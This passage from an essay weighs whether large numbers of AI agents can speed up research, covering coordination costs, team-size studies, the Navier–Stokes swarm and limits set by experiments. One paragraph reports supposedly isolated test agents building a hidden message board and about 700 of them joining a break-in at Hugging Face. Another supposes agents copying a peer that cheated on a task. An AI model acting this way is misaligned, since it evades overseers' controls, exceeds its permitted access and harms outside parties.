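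Trammell suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces its history. In early 2024, training took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Volunteers cut that to three minutes by January 2025 and later to two minutes and 20 seconds, through a long series of changes to the model, the training method and the arithmetic. His full paper also suggests studying this history. If the improvements work equally well on their own, people could have found them all at the same time, but if later ones help only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in order.

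Several teams have since run experiments that answer parts of the question. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun. It compares models rather than group sizes, but it suggests that time matters. The best model, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 3,010 after 24 hours and eventually reached 2,726 in a run of 8.7 days (lower is better).

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) comes closer to Trammell's design, with up to about 100 agents working on the same task. When the agents worked independently, 20 of them achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieved, depending on the task. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional one improved the score by 1.27 percent when the agents worked in teams, about twice the 0.64 percent when they worked alone.

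Results with small numbers of agents are also mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents side by side helped on three of four tasks and improved the average best score on one of them by 21 percent. It brought no gain on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, which was the most like the speedrun. Progress also slowed on most of the tasks as the agents' sessions grew longer, although letting agents forget their earlier work and start afresh helped on at least one task.

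In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their findings and had specialized roles wrote programs for AI chips that ran in 2 to 28 percent less time than the programs of agents that explored independently. This gain from better coordination is direct evidence that parallelization technology can improve, but it doesn't measure how fast the technology improves from year to year.

A full version of the experiment would need to run groups of one to many thousands of agents for the same number of days, and repeat this each year with the latest coordination tools. It would probably make parallel work look easier than it is in leading AI companies, because a speedrun attempt takes minutes and a large training run takes months. The useful result would be how fast the limit on the number of agents that can work together productively grows each year. Suppose that limit is now 100 times the number of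 agents available and doubles every year. If the number of available agents grows 3.4-fold a year, as inference capacity has recently done, it will reach the limit in just under nine years. It will never do so if the limit also grows 3.4-fold a year.

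## Coordinating thousands of AI agents

Even when a job divides neatly among a thousand workers, someone has to hand out the pieces, settle conflicts and fit the results together. If copies of an AI model do this better than people, Trammell's ceiling on the number of useful researchers could be very high. If they do it worse, most of the AI workers the world's chips can run would have to work alone or in small groups.

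### Why adding people can slow a project down

Frederick Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s and drew from it a rule that programmers call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and the people who know the project have to stop work to train them. Communication also grows faster than the team, because n workers form

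n(n − 1)/2

pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten workers form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and 10,000 form almost 50 million.

A hierarchy avoids most of these conversations. If 9,999 workers talk only to one coordinator, there are just 9,999 channels. But no manager can read that many reports, so organizations add layers of managers, and each layer passes on a summary that leaves something out.

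Economists ask a similar question about companies: if large firms can divide work more finely than small ones, why doesn't one firm employ everyone? *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) traces the question to Ronald Coase and reviews the usual answers. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so it gets lost when they hand work to someone else. Employees also have their own career interests, which are harder to align with the firm's interests in a larger firm. Beyond some size, these problems outweigh the gains from dividing the work.

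### Why copies might do better

In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI workers would escape most of these limits. A new copy would need no onboarding, and a company with one outstanding AI worker could run as many copies of it as its chips allow, whereas a human firm can only hope to hire someone similar. Copies also wouldn't have careers that put them in competition with each other. Imas and colleagues add that an agent can hand over its complete working state, including all its code and intermediate steps, so the next agent doesn't have to rely on a summary.

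But sharing everything requires a lot of reading. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 10,000 tokens an hour and read whatever the others write. Together they write 10 million tokens an hour and read about 10 billion. Doubling the team would roughly quadruple the reading, as it does the number of pairs in Brooks's formula. Large groups of copies therefore also need coordinators and summaries, but because they read much faster than people, they can grow larger than human groups before needing them.

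Identical parameters don't guarantee cooperation either. Shulman's superorganisms depended on copies that shared goals, but two sessions of the same model can work against each other if they have different instructions or information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a game in which agents were told to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, and across eight models, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative.

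### Twelve coders in one firm or two

Imas and colleagues separate two abilities that people often lump together. Competence is how well a worker does the tasks themselves, and coordination is how well the worker's output holds up as the group grows. In their example,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where m is the number of workers, L is their competence and c is their coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of working with more colleagues, and it shrinks output as long as c is below 1. Output per worker peaks at

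best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this second formula. Better workers raise output at every firm size, but only better coordination makes a larger firm worthwhile.

The coders in the example have a coordination of 0.75, so the best firm size is six. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units, while each member of a firm of six produces 5.0. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units if they split into two firms of six and 57.2 if they form one firm. The first row of the table gives these figures, and the other rows apply the same formula to better workers.

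| Competence | Coordination | Best size | Two firms of six | One firm of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.75 | 6 | 59.5 | 57.2 |
| 3.6 | 0.75 | 6 | 119 | 114 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 80 | 84 |

Doubling the coders' competence doubles output, but two firms still do better than one. Raising coordination to 0.90 puts the single firm ahead. The best firm size then rises steeply, to 57 workers at 0.97 and about 1,750 at 0.999. Once coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a big enough market one giant firm takes over. So if an AI model coordinated no better than the average person, it could outdo every person at every task and still work best in groups of about seven.

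The formula is only an illustration, as Imas and colleagues say, and nobody has measured c for AI agents. Focusing on the best size can also make large groups seem less productive than they are. At a coordination of 0.97, a firm of 10,000 produces only 12 percent less per worker than a firm of 57, a small loss for a company in a hurry. At 0.75, however, a firm of 10,000 produces only about a fifth as much per worker as a firm of six.

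The example also shows that copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, so adding more copies doesn't correct them. The coders' competence is only 1.8 because they write badly, and the firm's product needs both code and writing. If six writers with the opposite strengths replace half of the twelve coders and the firms mix the two groups, total output rises from 59.5 to 165, because each group makes up for the other's weakness. A well-chosen human team can therefore beat AI workers that are better than the average person.

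### What happens when teams get no extra compute

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful experiment so far. It compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every team had the same prompts, tools and total compute as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. Other teams had a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined a coordinator with debate. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, team and task.

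| Task | Score of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. They average almost zero (−0.3 percent) across all the tasks and kinds of team.

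The two extremes differ in whether the steps must be done in order. To analyze a merger, one agent could study the regulators while a second read the company's filings and a third looked at operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the lookup to one agent, an unnecessary supply check to another and the crafting to a third, then used up its budget on messages. Extra workers help little with ordered work like this, and here they did harm by using up steps that the task needed.

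Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. On a fixed set of tasks, better models will therefore need teams less, as the title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, suggests. But companies give better models harder work, and on that work a single agent may again succeed less than 45 percent of the time.

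In the experiment, the share of tasks that ended in failure rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Imas and colleagues repeat the finding that uncoordinated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the agents' token use.

Other studies found similar results. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that, with equal compute, a single agent nearly always matched or beat five kinds of team on multi-step reasoning problems. The exception is very long reasoning, in which a single agent starts to lose track of what matters. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them had to share a job.

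### Is there a best number of agents?

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents that discussed exam questions for three rounds, with each agent reading everything said before. With the larger models, accuracy rose and then fell as the group grew. Groups of the smaller models did worse than a single agent. In one version of the test, the larger Qwen2.5 model answered 61 percent of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight.

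The evidence for a peak at four agents is weaker than it looks. Each subject had 17 questions, which the groups answered three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is only four answers out of 51. The drop of 27 percentage points on logical reasoning between one agent and eight is harder to attribute to chance. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Every agent also read every message, which is close to the worst way to organize a large group, and the computing cost grew with the square of the number of agents.

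In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications with a version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. This doesn't establish eight as the ideal team size, because each agent could have used fewer tokens by having less to do, and this part of the study didn't measure how team size affected the quality of the applications or the time needed to build them.

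In a separate test with a weaker model, a team with a coordinator and fixed roles completed 86 percent of the required features, compared with 82 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. The team took about a third longer. Good organization seems to have kept the team from doing worse, but it brought little gain.

### Spending more than one agent can use

Equal compute is the right basis for testing whether teams are efficient, but companies often use teams to apply more compute than a single agent could use well. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that in an internal test at Anthropic, a team of Claude agents scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on research questions while using 3.75 times as many tokens. A single agent couldn't have used that many tokens effectively, because models of that period performed badly with so much text in one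 session. Running searches in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

That system's developers wrote the number of agents and their roles into the instructions by hand. Epoch AI expected this to become unnecessary, just as users no longer need to tell a model to think step by step. AI companies would instead train models to set the number of agents and divide the work themselves. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has since trained a model to direct its own swarm of agents.

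Ethan Mollick, who studies and teaches management, had expected people to spend years learning how to organize agents, much as they learned to run companies. By October 2026, he considered this a fairly large mistake, because newer models organize such work themselves (Mollick 2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*).

The experiments with measured results mostly predate these models. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The same kinds of team stayed ahead when the researchers tried newer models, which suggests that task structure matters whichever model is used. More recent results, such as those in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, are somewhat better for teams. Training agents to work together is still hard. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that agents in training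 easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labor.

### Do swarms add intelligence or only speed?

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that many agents can finish a job sooner than one, but doubts that they can solve much harder problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as more agents are added and may stop altogether, whereas forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that the gains continue. Based on the evidence, he thinks even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

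He reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weak evidence of how well agents work together, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available to run them.

In his newsletter *Import AI 475*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes Ord's analysis of how swarms of agents scale (Clark, 2026). Four agents need about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but they can finish in half the time because they work simultaneously. Multiplying the number of agents by ten is worth as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. This implies a λ, the return to adding researchers, of about 0.5 to 0.7. One version of Jones's growth models uses 0.75 for people, so by this rough comparison, copies work together about as well as human researchers, or slightly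 worse.

A value of 0.5 to 0.7 still allows large gains. If the pattern held up to 10,000 agents, they would be worth between 81 and 625 times as much as one. Ord's example has only four agents, so the calculation indicates only the rough size of the gain.

In September 2026 OpenAI used a swarm of AI agents on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The swarm had 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For some 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that within a finite time it can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a usable answer. The company also released a version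 of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of work. Ord estimates that a single agent could have got equally far in between ten months and six years. If so, the swarm added only speed, as Naam would say. But nobody has shown that an agent can work productively on one problem for years. If a single agent would have run out of ideas after a month, the swarm did something that one agent could never have done, and speed becomes harder to distinguish from intelligence.

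The swarm may not deserve all the credit. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model that might have solved the problem with far fewer agents. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their research, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). A leak wouldn't make the proof less correct, but it would mean that the agents started closer to the answer. Nine days after the announcement, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in an interview that coordination among agents accounts for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. He gave most of the credit to single agents that can work for a long time. Imas and colleagues cite the interview as evidence that AI agents still coordinate poorly.

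Others think Naam focuses on the wrong thing. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, writes that what matters is how much a colony of models can do together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect human-level AI to come from societies of agents that outdo any single model. They compare this to earlier steps in the history of life, such as the first multicellular organisms and the growth of human culture.

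Cells in a body and people in a society became useful to one another by specializing, but copies of an AI agent start out identical and can differ only through what each one reads and does afterward. Whether those differences are enough to make the copies useful to one another probably depends on the problem. In mathematics, agents that began with the same knowledge can still try different approaches and tell the others which ones fail.

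### When every copy makes the same mistake

Groups of people often do better than their members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. For workers who average their estimates, a standard formula in statistics gives the size of an equally accurate group whose members err independently:

equivalent independent workers = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the errors of any two workers. If r is zero, a hundred workers count as a hundred. If r is 0.2, ten workers count as 3.6, a hundred as 4.8, and 10,000 as just under five. These values of r are only examples, and people who went to the same schools and read the same journals also make correlated mistakes. Copies of a single model probably have a higher r than people do.

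Shared blind spots also matter when only one agent has to succeed. If a model can't come up with an idea that a proof needs, 10,000 attempts may all fail for the same reason. Companies could lower this risk by mixing models from different developers, but agents that don't share parameters lose part of the advantage Patel describes.

Checking also suffers, because a copy that reviews another copy's work may miss the errors that both would make. The agents that converted Bun to Rust reviewed one another, but they also had a compiler and thousands of tests, which can catch errors that every copy would miss. Lean provided a similar check on the Navier–Stokes proof. Swarms are therefore likely to do best on work that can be checked independently, but for much office work the only independent check is a person.

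Mistakes can also spread after the work begins, because agents that easily share good ideas could share bad ones too. If one agent gets credit for a task by cheating, others that see its work may do the same, even without a selfish motive or a career to advance.

If that happens, a company can't judge how 10,000 agents will behave by testing one at a time. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), an essay in Noema magazine, likewise argues that safety will depend on the setting that agents share as well as on each model.

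In July 2026, OpenAI was giving about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test in which each was supposedly cut off from the rest. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents found a storage area they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on a false belief about how the test was graded. About 700 of the agents then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, since the agents neglected their assigned task. It is also evidence that hundreds of agents can organize themselves without anyone planning it, which fits Mollick's view better than the 2025 results from four-agent teams do.

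### Separating speed from intelligence

Trammell's experiment with growing teams would measure how many agents can usefully work at once. To find out whether agents can also solve harder problems together, researchers would need two more comparisons. They could test copies of one model on unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check, such as theorems to prove in Lean. One agent would work on each problem for as long as it kept making progress, a group of copies would work without communicating, and another group of the same size would share its findings. All three would get the same total number of tokens, and the groups would range from ten to 10,000 agents.

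If the single agent eventually solves everything the groups solve, Naam is right that swarms mainly save time. If both groups solve more than the single agent, many fresh attempts beat one long one, and the copies don't need to coordinate. The test would show that coordination adds ability only if the group that communicates solves more than the group that doesn't. Adding a group of different models would show how much the copies lose by being alike.

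How well a swarm appears to perform also depends on how it is scored. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates swarms on tasks whose steps depend on one another and scores each run both by the share of steps completed and by the best single result. A swarm could do very well on the first score, which rewards breadth, but no better than one agent on the second, which is closer to what Naam means by intelligence.

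Comparing copies with people is harder, because no one can hire 10,000 mathematicians for an experiment. Researchers could start by giving the same jobs to teams of two to twenty programmers and to equally large teams of agents, then measuring how output per worker changes with team size. The results would give the first real estimate of coordination as Imas and colleagues use the term. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether coordination improves as fast as competence.

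OpenAI could run the most informative test itself. It still has the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, presumably in a version that has never seen the proof. A thousand copies running for 37 days, or a hundred running for a year, would use about as much agent time as the original swarm. If both groups also found a proof, the extra agents in the swarm had only made the work faster. If the smaller groups failed, the swarm's size had helped in some way besides speed.

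## Research when experiments are scarcer than researchers

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem could check their proof in Lean without testing anything in the outside world. This is seldom possible in AI research, where testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes chips. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a week and employs 1,000 researchers, each can run one experiment every ten weeks. With a million AI researchers, each could run one every 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years.

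Copying should matter most in research, because ideas drive long-run growth and, by Ord's equation L = CA, better software adds researchers without new chips. But the equation leaves out the compute that experiments need. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of the company's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent.

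A million extra researchers would still help somewhat. They could debate which 100 experiments to run, catch mistakes before a run starts and learn more from each result. How much they would speed up AI research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They replace the number of researchers in the equation for ideas with research effort F, which combines researchers L and compute for experiments E:

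F = (γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of experiments and σ is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimental compute. The table shows how research effort changes if the two inputs have equal weight and a company gets a million times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments.

| σ | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
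| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 76 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 320,000 |

If σ is above 1, Ord's condition for accelerating progress on a fixed number of chips still applies, so λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, and λ(1−γ) must exceed β. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. In that case a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

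They estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and a company reacts by using four times as much research compute per employee, σ is 2. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

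The other version counts experiments relative to the size of the models a company trains. If leading models become ten times as large, the same research compute allows a tenth as many full-size experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The economic model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

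### Why the specification decides the answer

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those ten years, and the companies shifted their spending toward it, as companies do when one input can easily replace another. But leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper while leading models use a thousand times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. Wages rose more slowly than the cost of full-size experiments, so the companies spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising faster, as they would if researchers couldn't easily replace it.

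The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments that a company can run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The 90 percent figure for OpenAI implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. An error that stayed the same every year would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both estimates.

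The baseline result is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate the price of compute differently, the baseline σ falls from above 1 to 0.89. In the table, that reduces the gain from a million times as many researchers from 320,000-fold to 76-fold. And if the baseline were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed σ, but it changed the answer completely.

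In practice, progress depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. A fixed thousandfold advantage wouldn't remove the limit on experiments, because the small tests still have to grow along with the leading models. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

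The later evidence on this is mixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and they think more research could improve the methods. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods for the main training run have cut the compute it needs 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Some improvements therefore help mainly at large scale, so a small experiment would understate their value. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

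### How close AI research is to speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues work without the missing elasticity by asking how much a better model must raise the productivity of AI research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point requires software about 15 percent more efficient. If 1 percent more research effort makes software 1 percent more efficient in the long run, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

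The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from a more recent model. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

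It may also overstate the gain in research, because experiments don't speed up when engineers do. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If a company spends its money efficiently, that share implies that 1 percent more labor raises research effort by about a third of a percent. Four times as much labor would then raise research effort only 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4), or about 3 percent a point.

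The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues use estimates in which 1 percent more research effort brings 1.2 to 1.9 percent more progress, which would lower the threshold to between 8 and 13 percent. The gain per point has probably been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that AI research was not yet self-reinforcing by mid-2026, but a poor basis for predicting 2028.

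Companies can also buy more chips. In a 2026 model of this by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, several kinds of research speed one another up and AI's output pays for more compute. Suppose 1 percent better software speeds up software progress by 0.6 percent and chip growth by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more chips speeds up both by 0.5 percent. With a fixed number of chips, progress fades because 0.6 is less than 1. If software and chips both improve by 1 percent, software progress speeds up by 1.1 percent and chip growth by 1 percent, which is just enough for growth to accelerate.

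These numbers are invented, but they show how two loops that are each too weak alone can be strong enough together. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues find that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The combined loop would be slower than a software-only loop because new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

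### More tokens than experiments

OpenAI's records are the most direct evidence of what happens when a company adds AI researchers much faster than chips. By Naam's figures, tokens per researcher increased 124-fold while experiments increased 1.6-fold, so each doubling of tokens came with only about 7 percent more experiments.

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents had worked less in total than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown significantly over that period. Agents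 may therefore account for only part of the increase.

Researchers do seem to have been waiting for chips. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses ready. This doesn't show how valuable those uses were, and when many experiments are waiting, the lowest-priority ones may not be worth much.

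People could also be holding up experiments. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference. If agents can watch a training run but can't build the software for the next one, extra tokens won't produce many extra experiments, even when chips are available.

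The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, because one good experiment can contribute more than ten routine ones. And the agents themselves use chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That share began very small, but if it keeps rising, the company will have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments.

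### Choosing better experiments

Researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip.

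Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95 percent interval: 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach in about 17 hours of computing a result that took the expert 40. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's pay.

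This skill multiplies E in the equation for research effort, so doubling what each experiment achieves is as good as doubling the chips. The skill is therefore valuable even if σ is close to zero and extra researchers add nothing by themselves. A few excellent AI researchers could halve the number of experiments waiting to run, while a million mediocre ones might not reduce it at all.

Part of the skill is predicting results, since an experiment with a predictable outcome isn't worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

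More thinking may also improve the choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write up to 200,000 tokens before each new experiment, it used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, and the total cost rose 53 percent. This is a small, direct measurement of labor replacing experiments. But the interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

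The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued and carried over to full-size research, it would have the same effect as a sixteenfold increase in chips each year, far more than chip production is adding. There are good reasons to doubt this projection. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so models have improved more at matching experts quickly than at surpassing them. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, though none of the experts' did either.

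The tasks were also unusually tidy, because each had a clear score that took minutes to compute. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, because they rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied. METR (2026) warns more generally that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. Experiments on a single H100 can't show whether good judgment about small models carries over to very large ones, which is the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

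AI will probably help most where tests need few resources, such as in making existing models run faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of these improvements have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

### Cells and patients

An AI company that runs short of experiments can buy more chips. Laboratory scientists often have to wait for living things, and money can't make an infection develop sooner. The development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, one of the fastest medical projects ever, shows which steps take the most time.

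| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the virus's published genetic sequence | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Making the first batch for a trial | January 13 to February 7 | 25 |
| Testing and shipping the batch, and getting permission to use it | February 7 to March 16 | 38 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first result | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |

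Designing the vaccine took two of the 310 days, so an AI scientist who designed it instantly would have shortened the project by less than 1 percent. In the large trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections starting two weeks after the second injection. Even the first volunteer could therefore add nothing to the count for 42 days, which is longer than the 31 days the whole project would have taken at ten times the speed.

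Some of the remaining time was spent waiting for infections, and more volunteers could have shortened that wait, though more copies of a scientist could not. The first result depended on 95 infections, and twice as many volunteers would have produced about twice as many infections a week.

Simulation would have helped most before the 310 days began. The design was so quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold a key protein in the right shape. Software such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict many proteins' shapes in minutes, while determining one in the laboratory can take months or years. Researchers still have to make the protein and test what it does in cells, animals and people.

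Automated laboratories mainly cut the time between experiments. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley made dozens of inorganic materials in 17 days by working around the clock and using earlier results to choose its next recipe, but each sample still had to spend hours in a furnace. Other chemists disputed how many of the materials were new.

Better choices about what to test can help here, as they do in AI research. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, though each would take just as long to test. Feedback would still be much slower than in AI research, where agents can test a change and see its effect the same day. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technological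 progress much, partly because experiments take time.

### Finding out whether experiments are the limit

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose two cheaper versions. In one, AI agents supply the extra labor. In the other, managers estimate how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

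Asking managers about a doubling would reveal little, however. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 47 percent when σ is 2.58, and no manager could guess accurately enough to tell the two apart. The difference becomes obvious with larger changes.

| Increase in researchers, same compute for experiments | Research effort at σ = 0.5 | Research effort at σ = 2.58 |
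|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 35 times |

A company could test whether more researchers make up for a shortage of chips by giving some teams a hundred times as many agents as others, which it could not do with people. The agents would have to be able to do the whole job, or the test would measure their weaknesses instead of the effect of the shortage. The test should end by training a large model with each team's best methods. If the teams with many more agents kept their lead in large models, thinking would be replacing experiments at the scale that matters. If the lead appeared only in small models, AI companies would have to add chips about as fast as researchers.

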